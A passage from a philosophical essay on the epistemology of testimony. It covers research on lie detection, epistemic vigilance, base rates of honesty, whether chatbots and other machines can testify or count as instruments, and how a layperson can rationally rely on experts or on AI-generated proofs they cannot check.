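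The two sides still disagree about what the filter contributes. In 1994, Fricker held that the hearer's evidence includes her impression that the speaker was normal, and that she must be able to cite this impression. Goldberg holds that the filter only has to be running and able to stop her from believing the speaker if something had been wrong. Both views require people's filters to catch a fair share of falsehoods.

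### How well people detect lies

In 1994, Fricker was optimistic that people could spot the warning signs of a lie. She wrote that a speaker's manner very often reveals his insincerity, because few people are expert deceivers. She thought honest mistakes were harder to spot.

Psychologists have tested the claim about lies many times, usually in the same way. Observers, often undergraduates, watch short video clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say after each clip whether the person told the truth. An observer who guessed at random would be right about half the time, and so would one who called everybody honest.

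In a 2006 meta-analysis of 384 research samples, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people judged 54% of statements correctly on average. People correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which is slightly worse than chance. The gap reflects what researchers call truth bias, a tendency to judge people honest whether they are or not. Bond and DePaulo also found accuracy within a few points of 50% for professionals, for people judging long-term acquaintances and for lies about serious matters. They wondered whether researchers should accept that, for people judging in real time without special aids, "many lies are undetectable".

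Michaelian used these results against Fricker. He took the average accuracy to be 57%, a figure from an older review, to avoid being accused of choosing the worst number. He also argued that for monitoring to work, lies would usually have to come with visible or audible signs, hearers would have to look for the right signs, and their verdicts would have to depend on what they noticed. Fricker mentions signs such as a hesitant voice and an insincere smile, which Michaelian says belong to a stereotype of the liar that seems to exist across cultures. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, concludes that researchers have refuted the popular theory that liars leak signs that make them easy to catch in the act.

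Michaelian concludes that monitoring gives hearers no larger share of true beliefs than blind trust does, and makes those beliefs no more sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the hearer would not have held it had it been false. He still agrees with Fricker that hearers need reasons to think a speaker trustworthy, so he infers that people have less knowledge from testimony than she supposes. He does not infer that they have none, because people sometimes discover lies by other means. For example, a wife may learn that her husband lied about working late when his colleague mentions the party, even though she saw no sign of the lie in his face.

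According to Big Think, the philosopher Joseph Shieber similarly accepts that people are vigilant towards one another but denies that this vigilance is "epistemic", because it is so bad at telling truth from falsehood.

In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker replies that Shieber's evidence doesn't show how people fare in ordinary life. She imagines researchers who lead their subjects through rooms full of holograms, trick mirrors and *trompe l'oeil* paintings, and then conclude that human eyesight is unreliable. Their results would hold for those rooms. She makes the same point with a birdwatcher who can tell robins from every other bird in her garden. On holiday the birdwatcher encounters "bobbins", which look almost the same as robins, and can no longer tell whether a bird is a robin, although her eyes and her skill haven't changed.

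Fricker applies this to lying with the example of Ella, a teenager whose friends seldom lie and blush when they do. Ella can tell when one of them is lying. Then her family moves, and many pupils at her new school are practised liars. Ella is as perceptive as before, but that is no longer enough to tell when someone is lying.

This is a good reason not to read the 54% as a fixed fact about human beings. It does less to support the claim that people monitor well in familiar settings. If people did badly in the laboratory because they didn't know the speakers, they should do clearly better with long-term acquaintances, but Bond and DePaulo found that they don't. Fricker also sets a very high standard, on which a hearer gains knowledge from testimony only if she would reject every false statement she might easily have met. Someone who misses half of all lies can meet that standard only if lies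 are so rare around her that she could not easily have met one. Fricker responds that even if people do fall short, we need not lower the standard, and could conclude instead that speakers and hearers together ought to do better.

### Epistemic vigilance

The experiments test only one kind of monitoring, which is attending to the speaker, for instance to his voice or his fidgeting. Herbert distinguishes this from checking his statement against what one already believes. A hearer who drove over a bridge ten minutes ago can doubt her neighbour's claim that it has been closed all day without studying his face. In the video studies, observers usually know nothing about the strangers or their affairs, so they have little to check a statement against.

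In a broader account of such checks, Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against being misinformed. Some of these may draw on the abilities people use to choose partners for cooperation, such as judging character and watching for cheats. Mercier (2017) reviews experiments and concludes that the mechanisms work well. People check whether a message is plausible given what they already believe, trust a source more if it seems competent and well disposed towards them, and evaluate the arguments it offers. On this account, someone who is bad at reading faces can still be hard to fool, because they can also judge the message itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sperber, in a 2013 reply, and Paul Harris and colleagues, in 2018, as arguing on empirical grounds against the pessimism of Michaelian and Shieber.

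The reply shows that one can't infer from the 54% that people are gullible in general, but it is less reassuring about hard subjects. Checking a statement against one's beliefs is partly a way of checking its content, and it works only if one has relevant beliefs. A hearer who knows nothing about blood chemistry will find almost any confident statement about it equally plausible, so she must judge the source instead. Mercier also allows that mechanisms which evolved in one setting may leave people gullible when they face something new, such as clever marketing or pervasive propaganda.

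### Does monitoring add anything?

Herbert argues that monitoring would be unnecessary even if people were good at it. He addresses reliabilists, particularly those who say hearers must monitor because their beliefs would otherwise be unreliable. Suppose a jar holds 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Someone wearing a blindfold will mostly pick red marbles, as will someone who inspects each marble first, so nobody needs to look if all that matters is mostly picking red ones. Similarly, if nearly all speakers are honest, a hearer who believes everything she understands will form mostly true beliefs. If reliability is all that knowledge requires of the way she forms her beliefs, both she and Polyanna can gain knowledge without monitoring.

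The argument depends on the base rate of honesty, the share of all statements that are honest. Timothy Levine and colleagues showed in 1999 that the base rate affects measured skill. They recorded two students making honest and deceptive statements, and edited the recordings into sequences that were 25%, 50% or 75% honest. Observers scored best on the most honest sequence and worst on the least honest one. Truth bias makes people better at recognising truths than lies, so their scores rise with the share of truths.

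Combining Bond and DePaulo's two rates with a base rate gives an estimate of how much monitoring helps. If 95% of statements are honest, then 10,000 statements include 9,500 honest ones and 500 lies. The 95% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the honesty of all human speech. The hearer judges 61% of the honest statements (5,795) and 53% of the lies (265) to be honest. If she believes only what seems honest to her, she believes 6,060 statements, of which 95.6% are honest. Without monitoring, 95% would have been honest, so she gains about 0.6 percentage points.

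The table repeats the calculation for a population in which only half of all statements are honest.

| Out of 10,000 statements | 95% honest | 50% honest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest statements that seem honest | 5,795 | 3,050 |
| Lies that seem honest | 265 | 2,650 |
| Share of honest-seeming statements that are honest | 95.6% | 53.5% |
| Honest statements that seem dishonest | 3,705 | 1,950 |
| Lies that seem dishonest | 235 | 2,350 |
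| Share of dishonest-seeming statements that are honest | 94.0% | 45.3% |

At the lower base rate, monitoring adds 3.5 points, but nearly half of the statements the hearer believes are still dishonest. At the higher base rate, even a statement that seems dishonest is honest 94% of the time, so a hearer who acted on her suspicions would reject almost 16 honest statements for every lie she avoided. Real hearers probably do better because they seldom reject a statement on a vague suspicion. The calculation assumes that people would recognise truths and lies at the same rates whatever the base rate, which may not be true where lying is common.

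These figures largely support Michaelian's claim that any base rate of honesty high enough to make monitoring reliable also makes blind trust reliable. Suppose a way of forming beliefs is reliable if at least 90% of the statements it leads people to believe are honest. Blind trust reaches that mark when 90% of all statements are honest, and monitoring reaches it at about 88.7%, so monitoring makes the difference only between those two rates. The range is this narrow because people are so bad at detecting lies. A hearer who correctly judged nine in ten truths and nine in ten lies would reach the 90% mark even if half of all statements were lies, whereas with blind trust only half of the statements believed would be honest. If checks on plausibility are much more accurate than judgements of manner, monitoring may help a good deal where honesty is less common.

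The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes, because it measures whether statements are honest, not whether they are true. Suppose that 95% of statements are honest, that honest speakers are right nine times in ten, and that everything a liar says is false. A hearer who trusts blindly will then have true beliefs 85.5% of the time, and one who monitors for lies 86.1%. Nearly two-thirds of the false statements come from people who believe what they are saying and so have no reason to look guilty, which means that watching for signs of guilt will not expose them.

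A defender of monitoring might reply to Herbert that knowledge requires the most reliable method available, and that monitoring is at least slightly more reliable than blind trust. Herbert rejects this standard because it would deny people knowledge they plainly have. If someone invented spectacles that improved on normal sight and everyone could get a pair, then by this standard people without them would no longer know what they saw. And if Katya remembers that she had pasta three nights ago and tells Fatima, Fatima can know it without checking the journal where Katya records her meals, even though checking would be safer.

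Herbert does not conclude that monitoring is pointless. He allows that knowledge may require something besides reliability, such as rationality or intellectual virtue, and that Polyanna may lack it. Many people who find her foolish probably have something like this in mind, since they would think no better of her if they learned that her neighbours were all honest.

His argument also depends on measuring reliability by the proportion of true beliefs that a method yields. Fricker's later essay instead counts a belief as reliable only if the hearer could not easily have formed a similar false one in the same way. Someone who draws a red marble from Herbert's jar while blindfolded could easily have drawn a blue one. By this measure, blind trust can be unreliable even when most speakers are honest, so monitoring is not redundant in principle. But monitoring at the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo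 found would be unreliable too, because hearers would miss more than half of the lies. Reliabilists who want to say that people often learn from one another must therefore give speakers most of the credit.

### What keeps people honest

Herbert uses social norms to argue that the base rate is high. Drawing on Paul Faulkner, he identifies the norm of truth-telling by the feelings that follow when someone breaks it. The liar feels guilt or shame, the person he deceived resents him, and onlookers disapprove and may punish him. He can lose standing, be refused help or be shut out of the group. People who have internalized the norm follow it even when nobody could catch them.

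Mona Simion reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter norm, which permits a speaker to assert only what she knows. When a community upholds this norm, speakers benefit from following it because they earn a good reputation and others become more willing to help them. The norm covers mistakes as well as lies, so a man who confidently gives directions to a street he has never heard of breaks it, even if he hopes he is right.

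These arguments give good reason to think that lying is less common than honesty, but they do not establish how much less common. There are also norms against speeding, yet plenty of drivers speed. The base rate of lying must also vary with the subject and with what the speaker stands to gain, for example when selling a used car.

Norms may themselves depend on monitoring. Sperber and colleagues hold that vigilance is crucial to keeping communication reliable, because speakers would have less reason to be honest if nobody ever caught them lying. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, attributes this reliability mostly to the honesty of speakers, a position he calls "quasi-Reidian". The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because hearers need not catch many lies for lying to be risky, particularly since they can catch a liar weeks later and tell their friends. But if vigilance does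 keep speakers honest, Herbert's argument shows only that a single hearer can do without it. Polyanna is like a customer who never counts her change and usually gets the right amount, but only because the shop's other customers count theirs.

Few of these supports apply to a machine in their usual form. Nobody has shown that a language model feels guilt or shame. That may not matter for the base rate, because a developer could train a model to avoid false statements, and the resulting habit could be as steady as a human conscience. It could also be weaker, or hold for only some subjects. Whether a model admits ignorance, as Simion's norm requires, also depends on its training.

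Sanctions also work differently for models. People can complain about a model or stop using it, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it. The developer has a reputation to lose, like a newspaper that answers for its reporters. But a reporter also fears for her own name while she writes, and it is doubtful that anything in a model has the same effect. The developer's incentive also depends on someone finding the errors, so it is weakest for outputs that people can't check. A customer who misses a train because of a wrong answer will find out the same day, but a mistake on page 800 of a proof that no one can follow may never damage the developer's reputation.

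A hearer also has fewer signs to watch for. Written text has no tone of voice or body language, although the studies suggest that this makes little difference. If a model's errors are more like honest mistakes than lies, signs of insincerity wouldn't help anyway. She can still check whether an answer fits what she already knows, but if the answer is a long proof in an unfamiliar field, she has little to compare it with.

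Someone who applies Fricker's default assumption of sincerity to a machine is in Ella's position at the new school. The machine may be more accurate than Ella's old friends, but she can't infer that from what she knows about them.

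## Can a machine testify, and does the answer change what the hearer must do?

The argument about outputs beyond human review assumes that a machine is a testifier. Fricker's defaults and the right to trust that Reid and Burge defend also concern testifiers. If machines can't testify, someone who reads a chatbot's answer may have less to do than someone who listens to a stranger, because the assessment requirement doesn't apply to her. Or she may have more to do, because she can no longer presume anything in the source's favour. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) describes the view that only humans can testify as a standard one in epistemology. Philosophers have defended it in several ways.

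### Giving one's word

On the assurance view, someone who tells you something gives you more than evidence. In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), Richard Moran contrasts telling a person something with showing her a photograph of it. A photograph of a flooded road is evidence of the flood whatever its owner thinks or intends. A friend who tells you that the road is flooded takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and offers you that guarantee as your reason to believe it. If you treated her words only as a symptom of her state of mind, you would be declining her guarantee. Edward Hinchman similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Both accounts explain why a hearer can feel wronged by a false report, and why a speaker can feel slighted when the hearer checks what she said.

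A machine seems unable to give this kind of guarantee. A chatbot can produce the words "I guarantee it", but nobody could hold the chatbot to them.

However, people learn from speakers who have guaranteed them nothing. Lackey describes a man who overhears one colleague telling another about an affair at the office. The speaker offered him no assurance, and he has no right to complain if the story is false, yet he seems to learn of the affair just as well as the colleague who was told. Moran's defenders can say that the eavesdropper merely has good evidence, but then good evidence is enough for knowledge, and a machine's output might supply that too. The assurance view gives a reason not to call the output testimony, but it does not show that people can't learn from it.

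### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make a stronger claim. Writers on the ethics of AI use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no human being can fairly take the blame. Sparrow and Flenady think a similar gap opens when a machine produces a statement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and whoever does so takes on a commitment to defend it with reasons.
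2. Only something that others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. So their outputs give people reasons for belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

In the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and rules out its being aluminium. Some of these commitments are practical. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what follows from the words, and so can't really mean them.

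Sparrow and Flenady rely on the near-consensus among writers on AI ethics that machines aren't responsible. Their own explanation is that ideas such as remorse and punishment make sense only for beings whose faces and bodies express feeling. Nobody could say, for example, what it would mean for a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

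They compare AI outputs to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks that something is red when it sees something red. A hearer can infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks correlate with red things. But the parrot has made no claim and has no further commitments to live up to. Brandom says it works at most like a measuring instrument.

According to Sparrow and Flenady, people overlook the gap because a person, such as a designer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the machine already. The person who vouches can't transfer that responsibility to the machine. If someone challenges her claim, citing the machine may excuse her for making it, but doesn't justify it. People may also hold someone responsible who never agreed to vouch for the machine, or who had no way to check it.

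The parrot is a problem for the claim that outputs give reasons only when someone vouches for them. A listener who has noticed that the bird is reliable has a reason to think something red is near, even if nobody has taken responsibility for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that the listener takes responsibility herself when she forms the belief. They also allow that people may not need a full explanation of how a machine works. It may be enough that someone known for sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable. But then vouching for a machine mainly requires grounds for thinking it reliable. The gap is more about who must answer for a mistake than about whether the output is evidence.

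Sparrow and Flenady also remark that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured, but could not stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so an inability to act is not a lasting difference between machines and people, and the argument has to rest on responsibility.

Vouching is hardest for outputs like the Yang–Mills proof. OpenAI could promise to take the blame if the proof is wrong, but this would give a mathematician little reason to believe the theorem. She would want to know the company's grounds for the promise. Sparrow and Flenady themselves think it highly problematic to hold people responsible for outputs they can do little to verify.

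### Speech as cooperation

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can't make assertions because they can't cooperate. He takes his idea of cooperation from Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect one another to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Suppose someone at a station asks a lost-looking stranger whether he needs help. If the stranger says yes and the questioner replies that he was just curious and wishes him luck, the questioner has broken the terms of the conversation he started.

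Almotahari calls the attitude a cooperative speaker needs "discursive respect". A speaker has it if she gives proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and acts accordingly, usually by trying to get things right for that person. Almotahari argues that in a joint undertaking this respect must be mutual, because a partner who benefits from it without returning it is mooching. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. But someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering does it no wrong. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for its users, and therefore can't be a cooperative speaker or make assertions.

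This conclusion is narrow, because Almotahari uses "assertion" for only one way of passing on knowledge, the one found in conversations that go as they should. In his sense, very young children don't make assertions either, though he accepts that people can learn things from them. He suggests that language models may pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does, or as macaques do with their signals. The argument doesn't support either reductionists or their opponents, because it concerns the speaker and not what the hearer must have.

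The inference from the closed tab is open to doubt. Almotahari suggests that people owe models no respect because a slight can't hurt a model. If that is why, a model could be thoroughly disposed to work out what a user wants to know and answer correctly, and still be owed no respect. Almotahari would say that this disposition isn't respect, because respect creates a claim to respect in return. He may be right, but a hearer who wants the truth needs a source that gets things right, and it isn't obvious why that source must also be able to suffer.

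### Speakers who don't believe what they say

Lackey's account of testimony gives some support to the view that machines can testify, although she doesn't accept it herself. She holds that hearers learn from what speakers say, so the speaker's statements must be reliable, but the speaker doesn't have to believe them or know that they're true. In one of her examples, a creationist teacher teaches her pupils the theory of evolution. The teacher doesn't know that the theory is true, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils can come to know it from her lessons.

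Another of Lackey's examples, the consistent liar, goes further. After a head injury, Bertha begins to lie constantly about what she sees. A surgeon then alters her brain so that her false beliefs exactly offset her lies. When a deer walks past, she believes it is a horse but says it is a deer. Bertha is insincere and her beliefs are mostly false, yet her statements are as reliable as a good observer's, so Lackey concludes that other people can gain knowledge from them. Some readers will feel that Bertha is more like a thermometer with two faults that cancel out than like someone telling them something, but they may still agree that her hearers learn where the deer are.

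Lackey reserves testimony for persons because persons have intentions, desires and goals. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify too. According to Freiman and Miller, he reasons that if a testifier needn't believe what she says, it is unclear why an instrument couldn't testify. Lackey can't reply that the instrument doesn't intend to inform its user, since she accepts that an eavesdropper learns from a speaker who never meant to inform him.

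Sanford Goldberg excludes machines for a different reason. He says that we can assess a speaker as rational or careless, and that how well she has conducted herself helps determine whether her hearer's belief is justified. A thermometer can cause a belief, but it has no conduct that could help justify it. Wheeler replies with an example in which a burglar steals a diamond and a trader buys it without asking questions. Both do wrong, but they break different norms, and the trader doesn't inherit the burglar's guilt. Similarly, he thinks the norms for making assertions don't determine whether a hearer has followed the norms for forming beliefs.

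The reply works for justification, but knowledge can also depend on the speaker, as it did for Wilma and Fred. The relevant feature of the speaker might be reliability, which a machine could have.

Christopher Green offers a simpler defense of machine testimony. He argues that if two beliefs have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same ability in the hearer and feel the same to her, then either both are based on testimony or neither is. A passenger who hears a departure time over a loudspeaker usually can't tell whether an employee or a computer is speaking, and uses the same understanding of English either way. The argument is persuasive for airport announcements but less so for chatbots, because whether beliefs from chatbots have the same epistemic status as beliefs from people is part of the dispute.

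### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

Freiman and Miller propose a middle position called quasi-testimony. A machine's output in words counts as quasi-testimony if the makers designed the machine to produce it in a way that feels to the user sufficiently like human testimony. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for a person testifying in the same setting. An automated airport announcement qualifies. So does the date printed on a digital photograph, because people read the numbers as a statement of when the picture was taken. An MRI scan does not qualify, since it isn't in words.

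The norm is meant to explain why users can expect more of such machines than of the weather. Suppose a recording tells a caller that she is third in the queue, but the system's designers picked the number to keep her on the line. She can fairly complain that they misled her. Philip Nickel and Wheeler think a machine can assert something only if it can be insincere in this way. Freiman and Miller find that too strict, because it would exclude a simple announcement of a departure gate.

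But a user can't tell from the wording of an output whether it meets the norm. A chatbot trained to sound helpful, with little regard for truth, could produce the same sentences as one trained with great care. The user therefore needs to know something about how the machine was developed before she can treat an output as quasi-testimony.

In 2020 Freiman and Miller also listed differences between human and machine assertion. One was that machine assertion follows a script and can't easily move to a new subject. Chatbots have since removed that difference. Freiman and Miller had said they would need to rethink their notion if machines began to make unscripted assertions and move between contexts.

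Freiman later proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but take the form of statements in natural language. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) then set out three conditions for "AI-testimony". The output must state a proposition or let the user infer one. An AI system must have generated and delivered it without another person's direct involvement. Receiving it must also feel to the user like receiving testimony from a human. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction doesn't give AI-testimony, nor does a phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother. Freiman doesn't require the machine to have intentions or to be a proper object of trust or blame, and attributes those to the people and institutions behind it.

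According to Freiman's full definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the statement is true. Taken literally, this is too broad. If a chatbot guesses someone's birthday and happens to be right, a user who believes it does not know the date. Freiman may only have wanted to distinguish this route to knowledge from others, leaving readers to supply a condition that excludes luck. But the definition then omits the condition that determines what a hearer needs.

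Other writers doubt that new categories help. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI systems can testify and argues that quasi-testimony is unnecessary. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* recommends leaving the concept of testimony as it is and treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists use one thing as a model of another. It draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished the respects in which a model is like its target, those in which it is unlike, and those not yet settled. This approach lets people borrow good questions from the study of human experts, so one could ask which AI system to rely on for tax advice much as one asks which accountant to hire. Someone still has to find out which of the answers apply to AI systems, and a hearer who forgets that she is using a model may assume that too many of them do.

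### Reading a model as an instrument

Ernest Sosa thinks that belief based on a device's reading is more basic than belief based on someone's word, and that knowledge from testimony is a special case of instrument-based belief. On his view, both people and instruments indicate the truth with law-like regularity. Someone who follows a satellite navigation device relies on its actual reliability, usually without knowing how it works or inferring from evidence that it is reliable.

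Freiman and Miller object that instruments are not reliable on their own. Even atomic clocks drift slightly, so the official second comes from a weighted average of several of them, and scientists recalibrate any clock that departs too far from the others. Early thermometers that worked on different principles agreed at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius but gave different temperatures in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists had to look for possible causes and adjust the instruments until they agreed as closely as possible. People can use a thermometer casually today because scientists did this careful work.

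This history supports Goldberg's more demanding view of instruments. He holds that reliance on a thermometer is "only as epistemically good as your own grounds for so relying", such as its past record or reasons to trust its manufacturer. In later work he adds that the norms that guide instrument makers can give users legitimate expectations. So a parent needn't study the physics of thermometers but does depend on a practice that keeps them accurate.

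Free-form text fits this picture badly. A thermometer measures one quantity within a known range, while a chatbot will answer questions about tax law, Roman history and algebraic geometry in much the same style. A single record of accuracy can't cover all these subjects. Errors in text may also be harder to notice, because a made-up reference in the usual format doesn't look like a mistake. By contrast, Freiman and Miller mention an obvious error in which a driver's card was automatically charged US$81 billion for a tank of petrol.

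The same sentence can also reach a reader in different ways. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of a statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. It might come from a calibrated chemical test, with standards, logs and later checks that can expose an error. A language model working only from text might produce the same sentence because such numbers are typical of these reports. Only the chemical test would have given a different figure if the sample had contained a different amount of lead.

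What a model writes can still depend on the facts. Reynolds allows that training on human writing can pass on some of the effects of past corrections. Tools can also connect a model to the facts more directly. A model that writes a program, runs it, sees a test fail and rewrites the program is responding to more than the style of existing programs. Reynolds therefore assesses the model, tools, records and reviewers together, for a particular task. Reynolds also makes predictions that experiments could test, such as that looking up records should help most where a model lacked access to them.

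If Reynolds is right, whether a chatbot is an instrument depends on what it is doing. It may work like one when it passes a sum to a calculator, but not when it supplies a reference from memory. Both results may appear in the same fluent paragraph, and the reader may be unable to tell which came from the calculator.

### Can a source pass on knowledge it doesn't have?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether testimony can generate knowledge or only transmit it. If it can only transmit knowledge, a hearer can't gain knowledge from the testimony of a machine that has none.

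Principles called "counter-closure" express this thought. According to the better-known closure principle, someone who knows one thing and correctly deduces another from it also knows the second. Counter-closure is the principle that someone who knows a conclusion only because she deduced it from a premise must have known the premise. A similar principle for testimony is that if a hearer knows something only because a speaker told her, the speaker must have known it. In a 2025 article, Matteo Baggio examines whether such principles prevent AI systems from giving people knowledge or understanding that the systems lack.

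Ted Warfield gave a well-known counterexample to the principle about deduction. A lecturer counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. Someone changed seats and he counted that person twice, so the correct number is 52. His premise is false, so he doesn't know it, yet he surely knows that he has enough handouts.

Fricker prefers to explain testimonial knowledge by what the speaker knows, not merely by the speaker's reliability, despite the obvious counterexample of the creationist teacher. *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony*, a short reply to her, raises problems for that view. Fricker allows one exception for machines. She calls automated announcements "fake testimony", but says that learning that a machine produced one doesn't undermine the hearer's basis for believing it, because what matters is that the announcement relays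 what is known.

This suggests a weaker principle, on which someone at the start of the chain must know, even if the hearer's immediate source doesn't. Freiman and Miller describe a policeman who sends a paperboy to find out how his wife is. The question passes through several people to the wife, who shouts that she is fine, and the answer comes back the same way. The messengers are responsible only for passing the message on accurately, but the wife knows how she is. Likewise, biologists know the theory that the creationist teacher presents, and someone at the airline presumably knows when the plane leaves.

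The weaker principle lets people learn from a chatbot what is in an encyclopedia it repeats, but not a new theorem. If the Yang–Mills proof is correct and the model found it without human help, nobody at the start of the chain knew the result, unless the model did. Bertha, the consistent liar, is a closer parallel than the creationist teacher, because nobody knows about Bertha's deer before her hearers do. Anyone who agrees with Lackey about Bertha should therefore reject the weaker principle too.

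Thermometers give another, more ordinary reason not to worry about counter-closure. When a parent takes a child's temperature, nobody knows the temperature until the parent reads the thermometer. So a source that knows nothing can give people new knowledge. A defender of counter-closure must say that it holds for testimony but not for instruments, and then it doesn't count against someone who treats a model as an instrument. Understanding is harder to get this way, since a reader could learn from a reliable source that a theorem is true without knowing why.

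### How the hearer's burden changes

Classifying a machine's answer as testimony or as something else can make the hearer's task easier or harder, depending on what she would need if a person gave her the same answer. The table compares the two main views about trusting people.

| Classification of the output | If hearers need reasons to trust people | If hearers may trust people without a defeater |
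|---|---|---|
| Testimony, as for Green and Wheeler | Same: she needs reasons to think the machine reliable | Same: she needs to understand it and have no defeater |
| Worthless as a reason unless a person vouches, as for Sparrow and Flenady | Roughly the same, but her reasons may concern the person who vouches | Rises: she must rely on someone who vouches or find grounds of her own |
| Quasi-testimony, as for Freiman and Miller | Same, though knowledge of the design norms may supply some reasons | Rises somewhat: she needs to know that such norms apply |
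| AI-testimony, as for Freiman | Left open | Left open |
| Instrument reading that needs grounds, as for Goldberg | Same: she needs a record or reasons to trust the makers | Rises: the absence of a defeater is not enough |
| Instrument reading that needs only actual reliability, as for Sosa | Falls: she needs no reasons of her own | Much the same, provided that the machine is in fact reliable |

Whether a chatbot counts as a testifier or an instrument makes little difference to someone who follows Hume, because he asks for evidence from experience in both cases. The classification matters more to Fricker's followers, who can't ask why a thermometer would say such a thing and so have to rely on its record or its construction. Lackey's dualism, which requires the hearer to have modest reasons and the source to be actually reliable, could apply to machines almost unchanged.

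Whether chatbots testify or are instruments in Goldberg's sense matters most to non-reductionists. On their view, a new user may believe a chatbot straight away if it testifies, but needs grounds first if it is an instrument. The distinction makes less difference for experienced users, who need grounds for trusting a chatbot either way because they know that chatbots sometimes invent references.

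Denying that machines testify is therefore a weak reply to the argument about outputs beyond human review. On Goldberg's view, a similar requirement for instruments would replace the assessment requirement. Sosa's view avoids this because it requires only that the source is in fact reliable. But a mathematician deciding whether to believe a 1,147-page proof can't use that fact unless she can find it out. She will want to know how competent the model is at proofs of this kind if she regards it as a testifier, or how anyone calibrated it for them if she regards it as an instrument. The scientists who developed the thermometer had no perfect one to calibrate against, but they could at least compare several in the same bath.

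## How can someone judge a source that knows more than they do?

A mathematician who wonders how far to trust a model's proof faces an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. A patient seems to need medical knowledge to judge this, and if he had it he would hardly need the doctor. People depend on doctors, mechanics and physicists without sharing their knowledge, and philosophers were arguing about how this can be rational long before language models appeared.

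### Knowing without having the evidence

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believes without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. He argues that such a belief can still be rational if he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it.

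Hardwig admits that this is an odd kind of reason, because it isn't evidence for the belief itself. Suppose a cancer researcher has studies showing that laetrile, a supposed remedy, doesn't cure cancer, and a layman learns that she has them. He now has reason to think the researcher knows what she is talking about, but the case against laetrile is no stronger than before.

A layman may be unable to repeat a researcher's work, judge its merits or even understand it. Hardwig still considers the layman's belief in the researcher's conclusions rational. If it weren't, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who reads a little about his heart and then diagnoses himself will usually do worse than one who defers to a cardiologist.

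Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which reports an experiment on "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. Hardwig remarks that many authors of such an article won't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

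Hardwig offers two answers to who knows the result and lets the reader choose. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what she knows, or only the group knows it, so that each physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), he puts more weight on the character of the people in the chain. DuVall reports in a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (Colorado State University, 2026), that Hardwig's 1991 paper requires a trustworthy source to be honest, competent, conscientious and able to assess their own knowledge.

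Both of Hardwig's answers fit the communal reading of the assessment requirement, which lets others do the assessing. But he also insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, the evidence was divided among many people, but somebody had each piece of it. If a model writes a proof that nobody can follow, the chain ends with the model. Hardwig's argument then applies only if a model can have good reasons for what it asserts and people can have good reasons to think so.

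### Goldman's answer to blind trust

Hardwig thinks a layman can expose only the more obvious quacks on his own. To do better he must ask other experts, and then he depends on them instead. Hardwig (1991) calls this sort of trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have his own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good.

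Goldman imagines a novice listening to two experts who contradict each other. Burge's Acceptance Principle may give the novice some right to believe each expert, but he can't be entitled to believe both, so he must learn something about the experts to choose between them. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He describes five kinds of evidence about who has more of this expertise: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts, interests and biases, and track records. DuVall uses the same kinds of evidence to ask whether a novice with only one source should trust it, which is the usual situation of someone reading a model's answer.

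### Arguments

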